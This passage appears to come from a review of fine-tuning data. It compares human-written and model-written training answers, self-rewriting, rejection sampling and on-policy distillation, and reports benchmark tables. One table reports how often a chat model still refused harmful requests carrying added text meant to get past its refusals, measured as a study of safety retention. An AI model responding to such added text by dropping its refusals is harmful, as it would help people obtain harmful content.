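Before rewriting, neither set of 1,000 examples was clearly better. The model-written set, Alpaca's longest answers, scored higher in four of the six comparisons, one of them by 0.01, and the human-written set, LIMA, scored higher in two. After rewriting, the model-written set scored higher in every comparison except MT-Bench with Mistral-7B.

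Model judges gave all of these scores, though Zhao and colleagues checked whether length alone explained them. Letting the students write longer answers barely changed their win rates. In a separate test that did not include LIMA, human evaluators who were told to ignore length preferred the student trained on Alpaca's longest answers to the one trained on the whole set in 71% of 425 comparisons.

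On four tests of knowledge and reasoning with known answers, fine-tuning on LIMA raised Llama-2-7B's average score from 53.1 to 55.9. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's longest answers added only about one point when they were unedited, but raised the average to 56.4 when they were rewritten. All the models were fine-tuned from the same base model, so Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how well fine-tuning prepared them to use the knowledge already in the base model.

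LIMA therefore beat the published version of Alpaca, but this does not establish that human answers beat model answers. A crude filter removed most of LIMA's advantage, and a cheap round of editing by another model then put the model answers ahead. However, the two studies used different base models, and Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison at 65 billion parameters, the size at which crowd workers had preferred LIMA.

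### Koala's two versions

In *Koala*, Geng, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) compared a chatbot trained on "distillation" data with one trained on the same data plus several public datasets. About 100 crowd workers judged both on two sets of 180 prompts. The version with the extra data did slightly worse, though the researchers say the difference may not be significant. They suggested that training on a stronger model's answers might be enough to produce a good assistant, provided the prompts resembled what users would ask.

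The experiment mostly shows that adding a large amount of loosely related data to a smaller set of relevant conversations didn't help. It doesn't test whether adding human answers helps, because more than half of the examples in the distillation set were already human-written. That set had about 30,000 ShareGPT conversations and 87,000 answers from HC3, about 60,000 of them written by people. Most of the added data contained model-written answers, including all of Alpaca and three sets in which people had only rated or ranked a model's outputs. In those three sets, the chatbot also trained on the answers that people had rated worse, which were labeled as unhelpful.

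### Replacing human examples step by step

In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) compared human-written and model-written examples more cleanly by keeping the source passages, task and amount of data the same. They used eight datasets, four for checking whether a passage supports a claim and four for answering questions about a passage. For every human-written example, they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same passage and three human-written examples as a guide, and had it write a new claim, or a new question and answer. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on datasets in which model-written examples replaced 0% to 100% of the human-written ones.

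For the question-answering sets, they measured how closely the student's answers matched the wording of human reference answers, using a score called BLEU.

| Share of model-written examples | CoQA | FairytaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
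| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

Replacing nine-tenths of the human examples with model-written ones lowered scores by at most 3.4 points, and the score on ROPES rose. Replacing the last tenth lowered scores by 4.6 to 26.3 points. Ashok and May also found that adding just 125 human examples to a training set of 5,000 reliably improved the result. The pattern held with other student models and with GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the teacher.

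One likely reason is that a few human examples are enough to show the student how answers in a dataset should look. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were longer than people's. On CoQA, moving from 90% to 100% model-written data cut exact matches from 36.2% to 13.6%. But the score stayed at 58.2% on a looser measure, which checks whether the student's answer contains the reference answer or the reverse. The student trained only on model-written data apparently gave many of the same answers in more words. Format can't explain the whole effect, because the looser measure fell by 8.9 points on QAConv and by 10.6 on ROPES.

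Ashok and May also checked whether human training examples help only because they share quirks with the human test examples. They trained students on some of the fact-checking datasets and tested them on another. Performance still fell as the share of model-written data rose, so the advantage of human examples carried over to a new dataset. This time the decline was steady, with no sudden drop at the end. That fits the idea that the first few human examples mainly teach a dataset's own conventions, which don't help on a different one.

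The model-written examples don't seem to have lacked variety. On the fact-checking sets, they contained fewer duplicates than the human-written ones, though they copied more wording from the passages, which people were more likely to rephrase. Unless told which to write, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote true claims about 90% of the time, so Ashok and May had to specify whether each claim should be true or false. A developer who didn't know the right balance of true and false claims would probably get worse data than they did.

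### The price of a human example

Ashok and May also estimated how many model-written examples would be worth as much as 200 human ones. They trained students on model-written datasets of various sizes and fitted a curve:

$$y = a_0 + a_1 \log x$$

where $x$ is the number of examples and $y$ is the score. They then added 200 human examples, measured the new score $y^*$ and solved for the number of model-written examples that would have produced it:

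$$x^* = \exp\left(\frac{y^* - a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a_1$ is 2 and that adding 200 human examples to 3,000 model-written ones raises the score by 3 points. Then $x^* = 3{,}000 \times e^{3/2}$, or about 13,400, so the human examples raise the score as much as about 10,400 extra model-written ones would. If the gain were 5 points, they would match about 33,500. Because of the exponential, a small error in the measured score can cause a large error in the estimate.

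On WANLI, one of the fact-checking sets, the average estimate was about 17,700 model-written examples, or 88 for each human one. Human annotation would then be cheaper if a human example cost less than 88 times as much as a model-written one. (The paper gives a ratio of 73 and reverses the two prices.) At Alpaca's price of about one cent per example, the break-even price for a human example would be 88 cents. The average estimate was about 1,200 for FEVER and 282,000 for FairytaleQA. Ashok and May advise against taking such figures literally. They read the largest ones as a sign that human data may sometimes allow performance that no amount of model-written data can reach.

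These tasks are much narrower than a chatbot's tasks. Each has a short answer and a human convention for what counts as correct, and the student can learn that convention from about a hundred examples. A request for travel advice has no such convention, so the results don't imply that 125 human answers would improve Vicuna.

### Human prompts with model-written answers

People can also write the prompts and let a model write the answers. In Ma and colleagues' English experiments, student models trained on real users' prompts with answers from an open model consistently did better than those trained on existing datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that fine-tuning data still needs a human contribution, even when a model writes every answer.

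The finding is consistent with the results for ShareGPT, which also paired users' prompts with model-written answers and had the highest average of the twelve individual datasets. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the prompts, because the datasets could also differ in size and teacher quality. A direct test would have one teacher answer equal numbers of human-written and model-written prompts on similar subjects.

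### Role-play, subjective tasks and less common languages

Human-written answers may be a better target where quality depends on more than correctness and organisation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, studied a simulated negotiation from a company that sells communication training. The company's writers had scripted the conversation, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model wrote an alternative for each of 23 replies. The 38 participants saw both versions of about half the replies, in random order, and chose the one that fitted better. They later rated each reply.

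Most participants rejected the model's reply at 20 of the 23 points in the conversation. Ratings of the human replies improved over the conversation, while ratings of the model's declined. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the gap shifted in favour of the human replies by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 over the whole conversation. Votes varied widely between turns, with the model's reply winning 5% at turn 12 and 68% at turn 19, and unlike the ratings, they showed no significant trend over time. Lu and colleagues then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge replies in three more scenarios, and the gap also widened in its verdicts.

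The human replies had some advantages, because professionals had written them in advance as part of a complete script and the model had to follow the same sequence of turns, including user lines that fitted the human version. The model was good at using background facts about the scenario, and at first it was rated higher than the script on this.

Lu and colleagues compared the replies themselves and did not train student models on each kind, so their study shows only which text would be better to copy. It also gives a reason for caution, because they had already fine-tuned the model on 90 high-quality scenarios for this purpose, and it still did not keep up with the script over a long conversation.

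Ashok and May cite a study by Li and colleagues (2023), which found that model-written data was less useful for training text classifiers when the task was more subjective. If readers disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic, a single model's examples may represent only one of their views.

Ashok and May repeated their fact-checking experiment in Arabic, Georgian and Indonesian. A little human data helped in all three, but the share of model-written data at which performance dropped sharply varied by language. They suspect that this share depends on how much text exists in a language, since a teacher model that has seen little Georgian may write poorer Georgian examples. Ma and colleagues' Japanese-language student models also lacked knowledge of Japanese culture, which Japanese writers might have supplied.

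### Chatbot use by paid writers

All of these comparisons assume that people wrote the human data themselves. OpenAI's contractors wrote the InstructGPT demonstrations before ChatGPT existed, but a paid writer can now paste a prompt into a chatbot and submit the reply. Using a text classifier and keystroke records, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model for a summarising task.

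Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for the same behaviour in July and August 2025. They paid 250 people in the United States to answer a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded typing, copying, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They suspected under 10% of respondents on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model for at least one written answer. The suspected answers were longer and more detailed than the others.

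Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model, and they counted people who had only used one to polish their own writing along with those who had copied a complete answer. Each of the five versions of the survey had only about 50 respondents, who were paid $1.25 or $2.50 to give opinions rather than write demonstrations. OpenAI tested, trained and supervised its contractors, so a careful developer might see much less model use. On the other hand, demonstrations take longer to write than survey answers, and a chatbot is better suited to writing them.

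Simple measures to stop people from using language models had mixed results. Xu and Malkin found no use on Prolific when they asked people to avoid it, though there had been little to begin with. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use but made the answers worse, possibly because workers who would have pasted in fluent text typed careless answers instead.

Undisclosed model use would tend to make human-written and model-written datasets look more alike in comparisons. Its effect on the trained model may be small, if Ashok and May's results apply more widely. They found that models trained on data that was three-quarters model-written performed almost as well as models trained on fully human data. One of their "human" datasets, WANLI, was already a mixture, since GPT-3 drafted its examples before crowd workers revised and labelled them. Replacing the last few human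 examples made the most difference, so the greater risk is to a developer who pays for a small set of human examples to add to model-written data and receives more model-written text.

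## Why model-written answers are often easier to learn from

Even answers that people wrote themselves can teach a student model less than another model's answers to the same questions. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,000 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, using either the dataset's human solutions or solutions from GPT-4. The student solved 41.3% of the test problems before fine-tuning, 43.4% after training on the human solutions, and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. The researchers attribute much of the difference to familiarity, meaning that GPT-4's wording was closer to what the student would have written. Their data suggest that familiarity explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

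### The same questions with different answers

Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second student (Llama-2-13B), a second teacher (Claude 3.5), and four more datasets. ECQA contains common-sense multiple-choice questions with written explanations, and MBPP, like HumanEval, contains short programming problems.

| Task | Student | Before training | Human answers | GPT-4's answers | Claude's answers |
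|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mistral | 41.3 | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama | 35.0 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| MATH, algebra | Mistral | 18.5 | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 |
| MATH, algebra | Llama | 12.5 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| ECQA | Mistral | 50.4 | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 |
| ECQA | Llama | 59.7 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| MBPP | Mistral | – | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 |
| MBPP | Llama | – | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |
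| HumanEval | Mistral | – | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 |
| HumanEval | Llama | – | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |

Llama gained much less than Mistral from the switch to model-written answers. On MBPP it gained almost nothing, and on HumanEval it solved about one problem fewer after training on Claude's answers than after training on human-written ones.

Human answers could also damage skills the student already had. After training on human algebra solutions, Mistral's GSM8K score fell from 41.3% to 26.4%, while GPT-4's algebra solutions raised it to 55.3%. Llama's GSM8K score started at 35.0% and hardly changed with either set (36.0% and 35.0%), but fell to 31.7% with Claude's algebra solutions. Training on ECQA's human explanations cut Llama's score to 13.2%, while GPT-4's explanations raised it to 37.9%. The human explanations average only 74 tokens, so Llama may have learned to answer briefly and skip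 the working that maths problems need.

Accuracy can't explain these results, because the human solutions were the answer key and the researchers apparently used GPT-4's maths solutions without removing wrong ones. However, both student models were already chat models, with established ways of answering that unfamiliar text could disrupt, and base models have fewer of these. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, which started from base models, training on human-written worked solutions raised maths scores more than training on ShareGPT did.

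### Perplexity as a measure of familiarity

Ren and colleagues measure familiarity by perplexity, calculated before the student has trained on the answer. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the fine-tuning loss averaged over the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The student's average uncertainty per token was therefore the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If the student gave each token of a reworded answer a probability of 0.5, that answer's perplexity would be 2.

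Mistral's average perplexity on GSM8K was 4.5 for the human solutions and 2.4 for GPT-4's. On ECQA, it was 51.3 for the human answers and 6.4 for GPT-4's. Ren and colleagues suggest that one model's answers are more predictable to another because both learned from overlapping text, or because different models tend to develop in similar ways. The student models' earlier chat training may also have contributed, since it had already taught them to write like an assistant.

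Some of the unfamiliarity may come from the datasets rather than from human writing in general. In one of the paper's examples, the human GSM8K solution repeats each calculation in double angle brackets, a notation the dataset's makers added so that a model could use a calculator. If those marks stayed in the training data, they would have raised the perplexity of the human solutions.

### Separating familiarity from extra detail

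GPT-4's solutions were also longer than the human ones, and a student model might learn more from the extra steps. To test this, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 produce several versions of each solution and trained Mistral on each set.

| Solutions in the training data | GSM8K: tokens | GSM8K: perplexity | GSM8K: score | Algebra: tokens | Algebra: perplexity | Algebra: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
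| Human | 129 | 4.54 | 43.4 | 163 | 5.83 | 20.6 |
| Human, reworded by GPT-4 | 157 | 4.77 | 47.1 | 267 | 3.51 | 31.0 |
| Human, split into steps by GPT-4 | 236 | 2.67 | 49.9 | 370 | 2.65 | 21.0 |
| Human, split into detailed steps by GPT-4 | 315 | 2.59 | 50.6 | 484 | 2.62 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4's own, step by step | 283 | 2.27 | 57.4 | 452 | 2.25 | 23.9 |
| GPT-4's own | 180 | 2.35 | 59.7 | 329 | 2.20 | 30.2 |

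Extra detail isn't the main cause. The most detailed algebra solutions were three times as long as the human ones but raised the score by less than two points. On GSM8K, training on GPT-4's plain solutions gave a higher score than training on any of the three longer sets.

Perplexity doesn't predict the scores reliably either. Human solutions reworded by GPT-4 gave the best algebra score, at least seven points above three sets with lower perplexity. GPT-4 was told to keep the human reasoning, so on algebra, human reasoning in a model's words worked as well as the model's own reasoning. On GSM8K, similar rewording by GPT-4 helped only a little, while Claude's rewording raised Mistral's score to 61.4%, higher than either teacher's own solutions did.

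A second experiment kept the content closer to constant. Ren and colleagues had each teacher paraphrase its own answers and measured the student's perplexity on both versions. They put the more familiar, lower-perplexity version of each answer in one dataset and the less familiar version in another. Across two teachers, two students and three tasks, students trained on the more familiar set scored higher in all 12 comparisons, though once by only 0.1 points. When Mistral was trained on GPT-4's answers, it scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the more familiar set and 54.7% with the less familiar one. On algebra, it scored 30.3% and 23.1%.

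This is the best evidence that familiarity matters, and it gives a rough idea of how much. GPT-4's less familiar GSM8K answers had a perplexity of 5.58, higher than that of the human solutions, yet Mistral scored 11 points more after training on them. Familiarity, as measured by perplexity, seems to account for about a third of the gap between GPT-4's solutions and the human ones on GSM8K, and could account for most of it on algebra. These estimates may be too high, because paraphrasing can also introduce mistakes or awkward notation, which would make the less familiar answers worse training data for reasons other than familiarity.

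### Answers in the student's own words

If familiarity helps, a student should also benefit from training on human answers it has rewritten itself, without a stronger model. Ren and colleagues showed Mistral two of its own correct solutions as examples of its style and had it rewrite the human solutions to match. They kept only the rewrites that ended with the right answer, which were 73.7% on GSM8K, 91.2% on ECQA and 24% on algebra. Training on the rewrites gave 51.0% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 43.4% for the full set of human solutions, and 69.0% against 68.0% on ECQA. On algebra, the 240 usable rewrites gave 19.6%, while the human solutions to the same 240 problems gave 17.4%. The researchers did not try this with Llama-2-13B because it was not good enough at following the examples.

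In another version, GPT-4 corrected the mistakes in the student's own answers with as few changes as possible. After training on these answers, Mistral scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 31.4% on algebra, close to its results with GPT-4's own solutions, even though the corrected answers were shorter. GPT-4 often failed to fix an answer completely, so some of this training data was still wrong.

Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had already developed a similar method to stop fine-tuning from damaging a chat model's other abilities. The student sees a question with its reference answer and writes its own version of the answer. For maths, the researchers kept the original answer whenever the rewrite reached a different result. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last three rows show how often the model replied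 safely to harmful requests that had extra text added to get past its refusals.

| Training data | Test | Before training | Original answers | Student's rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 29.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| OpenFunctions (use of software tools) | OpenFunctions | 19.6 | 34.8 | 36.6 |
| OpenFunctions | GSM8K | 29.4 | 21.5 | 29.1 |
| MagiCoder (programming) | HumanEval | 13.4 | 18.9 | 18.3 |
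| Dolly | Safe replies | 88.9 | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| LIMA | Safe replies | 88.9 | 58.1 | 78.1 |
| Alpaca | Safe replies | 88.9 | 52.7 | 86.2 |

Training on the rewrites matched or beat training on the original answers on the task itself, except for a small loss on HumanEval. The larger benefit was preserving what the model could already do. When Yang and colleagues mixed original answers and rewrites in different proportions, a larger share of rewrites led to smaller changes in the model's weights and less forgetting.

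Training on Alpaca's answers, which text-davinci-003 wrote, weakened the model's refusals slightly more than training on LIMA's mostly human-written answers. This is evidence against Ren and colleagues' idea that any model's text is familiar to another model. Whether answers are in the student's own wording seems to matter more for preserving its existing behaviour than whether a person or a model originally wrote them.

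### Sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones

Rewriting still requires a reference solution for every question. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, needed only a way to check the result. They worked with Google's PaLM 2 models on two datasets, MATH and APPS, a set of programming problems, and repeated three steps:

1. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 maths problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems.
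2. A program compared the final answers with the answer key, or ran the code on test cases, and discarded the failures. The researchers kept at most ten solutions per problem, so that easy problems would not dominate.
3. They fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the solutions that were left, and used the result to write the next batch.

The loss is the ordinary one with a reward $r$, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one:

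$$L = -\sum_i r(x_i, y_i)\,\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The model itself wrote every training solution, so the text tends to be familiar to it. If the model solves a problem 30% of the time, 32 attempts yield about ten correct solutions. If it solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts have only a 48% chance of yielding at least one, so very hard problems are often missing from the data.

Singh and colleagues report that test accuracy on MATH improved by 5.94% for PaLM 2-S and 6.34% for the larger PaLM 2-L. PaLM 2-L reached 41.9% after three rounds, but only 40.3% after a single round with three times as many solutions. On the smaller programming dataset, a second round made the results worse, probably because the model had begun to overfit the training problems.

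They also compared training on about 5,000 maths questions with either one human solution or one correct model solution for each. The model's solutions still worked better. PaLM 2-S also learned more from the larger model's solutions than from human ones. These students were pretrained models, not chat models, so the advantage doesn't depend on preserving a chat model's existing behaviour. The researchers think model-written solutions may work better because they are closer to what the students would write, but the researchers did not measure perplexity or vary it separately.

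The method depends on a check that wrong reasoning rarely passes. Ren and colleagues lacked such a check when they had Mistral attempt each ECQA question five times and kept one answer that chose the right option. Training on those answers gave 58.6%, nearly ten points below training on the human explanations. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many had reached the right option by unsound reasoning. ECQA questions have five options, so five random guesses would include the right one on about two-thirds of the questions. A guess is much less likely to match a numerical answer or pass a set of programming tests. Requests for advice or a short story usually have no such test, so developers would have to use a person's or a model's opinion instead.

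Showing the model the answer first doesn't solve the problem. In Singh and colleagues' early experiments, this led to many more solutions that reached the correct final answer through incorrect reasoning.

### Why the strongest model is not always the best teacher

If a student learns best from answers close to its own, a very capable teacher might be a poor match for a small student. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 prompts and trained five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on the answers. The largest teacher in a family was often not the best. Students of Llama-3.1-70B did better than students of Llama-3.1-405B, and Gemma-2-9B was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27B for almost all of the base models. Gemma-2-2B learned most from its own chat version, which is about the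 same size.

The researchers compare the largest teachers to a college textbook in a primary school. They tested this idea by ranking the teachers before training, using only the teachers' answers and the untrained student, and comparing that ranking with the one after training. Ranking by the student's perplexity on the answers gave an average rank correlation of only 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and for one student the correlation was slightly negative. Ranking by the best of three reward models, which score answer quality, gave an average of 0.87 without using any information about the student.

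Xu and colleagues then combined quality with familiarity in a compatibility-adjusted reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average reward, $L$ is the student's average loss on the answers before training, and $\beta$, set to 3, determines how much unfamiliar text counts against a teacher. Suppose that a large teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and a loss of 1.0, and a medium-sized teacher's have 9 and 0.7. The large teacher scores 10/4 = 2.5 and the medium one scores 9/3.1 ≈ 2.9, so the medium one ranks higher. The combined measure had an average correlation of 0.89, only slightly better than quality alone, so these results weakly support the textbook explanation. They do show that a teacher's size is a poor guide.

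GPT judges also scored all the students. GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers in one comparison, and Xu and colleagues suspect this was because it wrote shorter answers, which the judges tend to score lower. Their study did not cover specialised training data for mathematics or complex reasoning, where R1's students learned a great deal from a much larger teacher.

### Letting the student write and the teacher score

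In ordinary distillation, the student always continues text that its teacher wrote. When people use the student, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes that the teacher would seldom make. On-policy distillation trains it on that text instead. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the student writes an answer, and both models then calculate their probabilities for the next token at every position in it. In the simplest version, each token $y_t$ receives the score

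$$A_t = \log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. Suppose the student is working out 17 × 24 and writes "17 × 20 = 350". If the student gives "350" a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.002, the score is $\log 0.01 = -4.6$. The teacher also scores the tokens that follow, so the student gets feedback on how to continue after an error, which a dataset of the teacher's correct solutions would not provide.

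On average, these scores move the student towards a lower reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models differ that gives most weight to what the student tends to write. *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains that this measure penalises the student for writing things the teacher would not, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's ways of answering. A small student can therefore learn one good method and ignore the others. As in other kinds of distillation, the student won't necessarily learn to say when it doesn't know something.

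The method gives feedback on every token and needs no answer key, unlike selecting answers by checking whether they are correct. But as *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) points out, the feedback doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, so a teacher can reward steps that lead to a wrong one. The teacher must also provide its token probabilities, which rules out proprietary models that return only text. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, adds that the teacher and student must split text into the same tokens.

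By October 2026, *DIAL-OPD* (2026) described on-policy distillation as a standard part of training after pretraining. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies it earlier in training. The student continues passages from pretraining text for up to 512 tokens, and the teacher scores the continuations.

*DIAL-OPD* also found a weakness in the scores. A token gets the same score whether the student and teacher give it probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or of 0.0001 and 0.001, because the teacher's is ten times higher in both cases. But in the second case both probabilities are very low, and the score provides little information about what the student should write. In an experiment that trained only on the 10% of tokens with the largest scores, these low-probability tokens made up 20.6% of the selection but 49.8% of the total score. Replacing them with other tokens reduced an early stall in training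 and improved the student's final accuracy. The experiment compared two versions of on-policy distillation, so it doesn't show how much a student gains from writing its own answers.

### When a human expert can't improve the answer

A familiar answer is useful only if it is also good, and human demonstrations were long favored because experts knew more than models. OpenAI tested this in medicine in 2025 with HealthBench, a benchmark made with 262 doctors from 60 countries. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that doctors writing without help scored lower than OpenAI's models from September 2024, but could improve those models' answers by editing them. The models from April 2025 also scored higher than the doctors writing alone, and doctors' edits no longer improved these models' answers.

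GPT-4.1 graded the answers and was also one of the models being compared, though it agreed with doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies, so the result is better evidence of skill at writing chatbot answers than of medical skill. It is still relevant to training because demonstrations have to be chatbot answers.

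The doctors in OpenAI's newer HealthBench Professional had unlimited time and internet access. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, they scored 43.7, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8) and below Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) and GPT-5.4 (48.1). A version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians scored 59.0. OpenAI also said that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above those of other physicians. AI-Rx, a physician's newsletter, calls this claim suspicious and asks how experts with unlimited time and tools could lose.

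*Editing with AI* (2025) studied doctors answering patients' questions with and without a model's help. Raters marked 14 answers as harmful when doctors wrote alone, compared with 7 and 5 in two conditions where a model helped. The answers written with help were also more detailed, although the doctors often worked to shorten them.

None of these studies trained a student model on the two kinds of answer. But if doctors can't improve a model's answer, paying them to write one from scratch is unlikely to produce a better demonstration. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a different role for doctors, who review example answers, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures. A fluent draft can influence the reviewer, though. When the doctors in *Editing with AI* could edit a model's drafts directly, they changed only 34 of 144, and the researchers warn that relying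 on drafts could gradually shift doctors' judgment.
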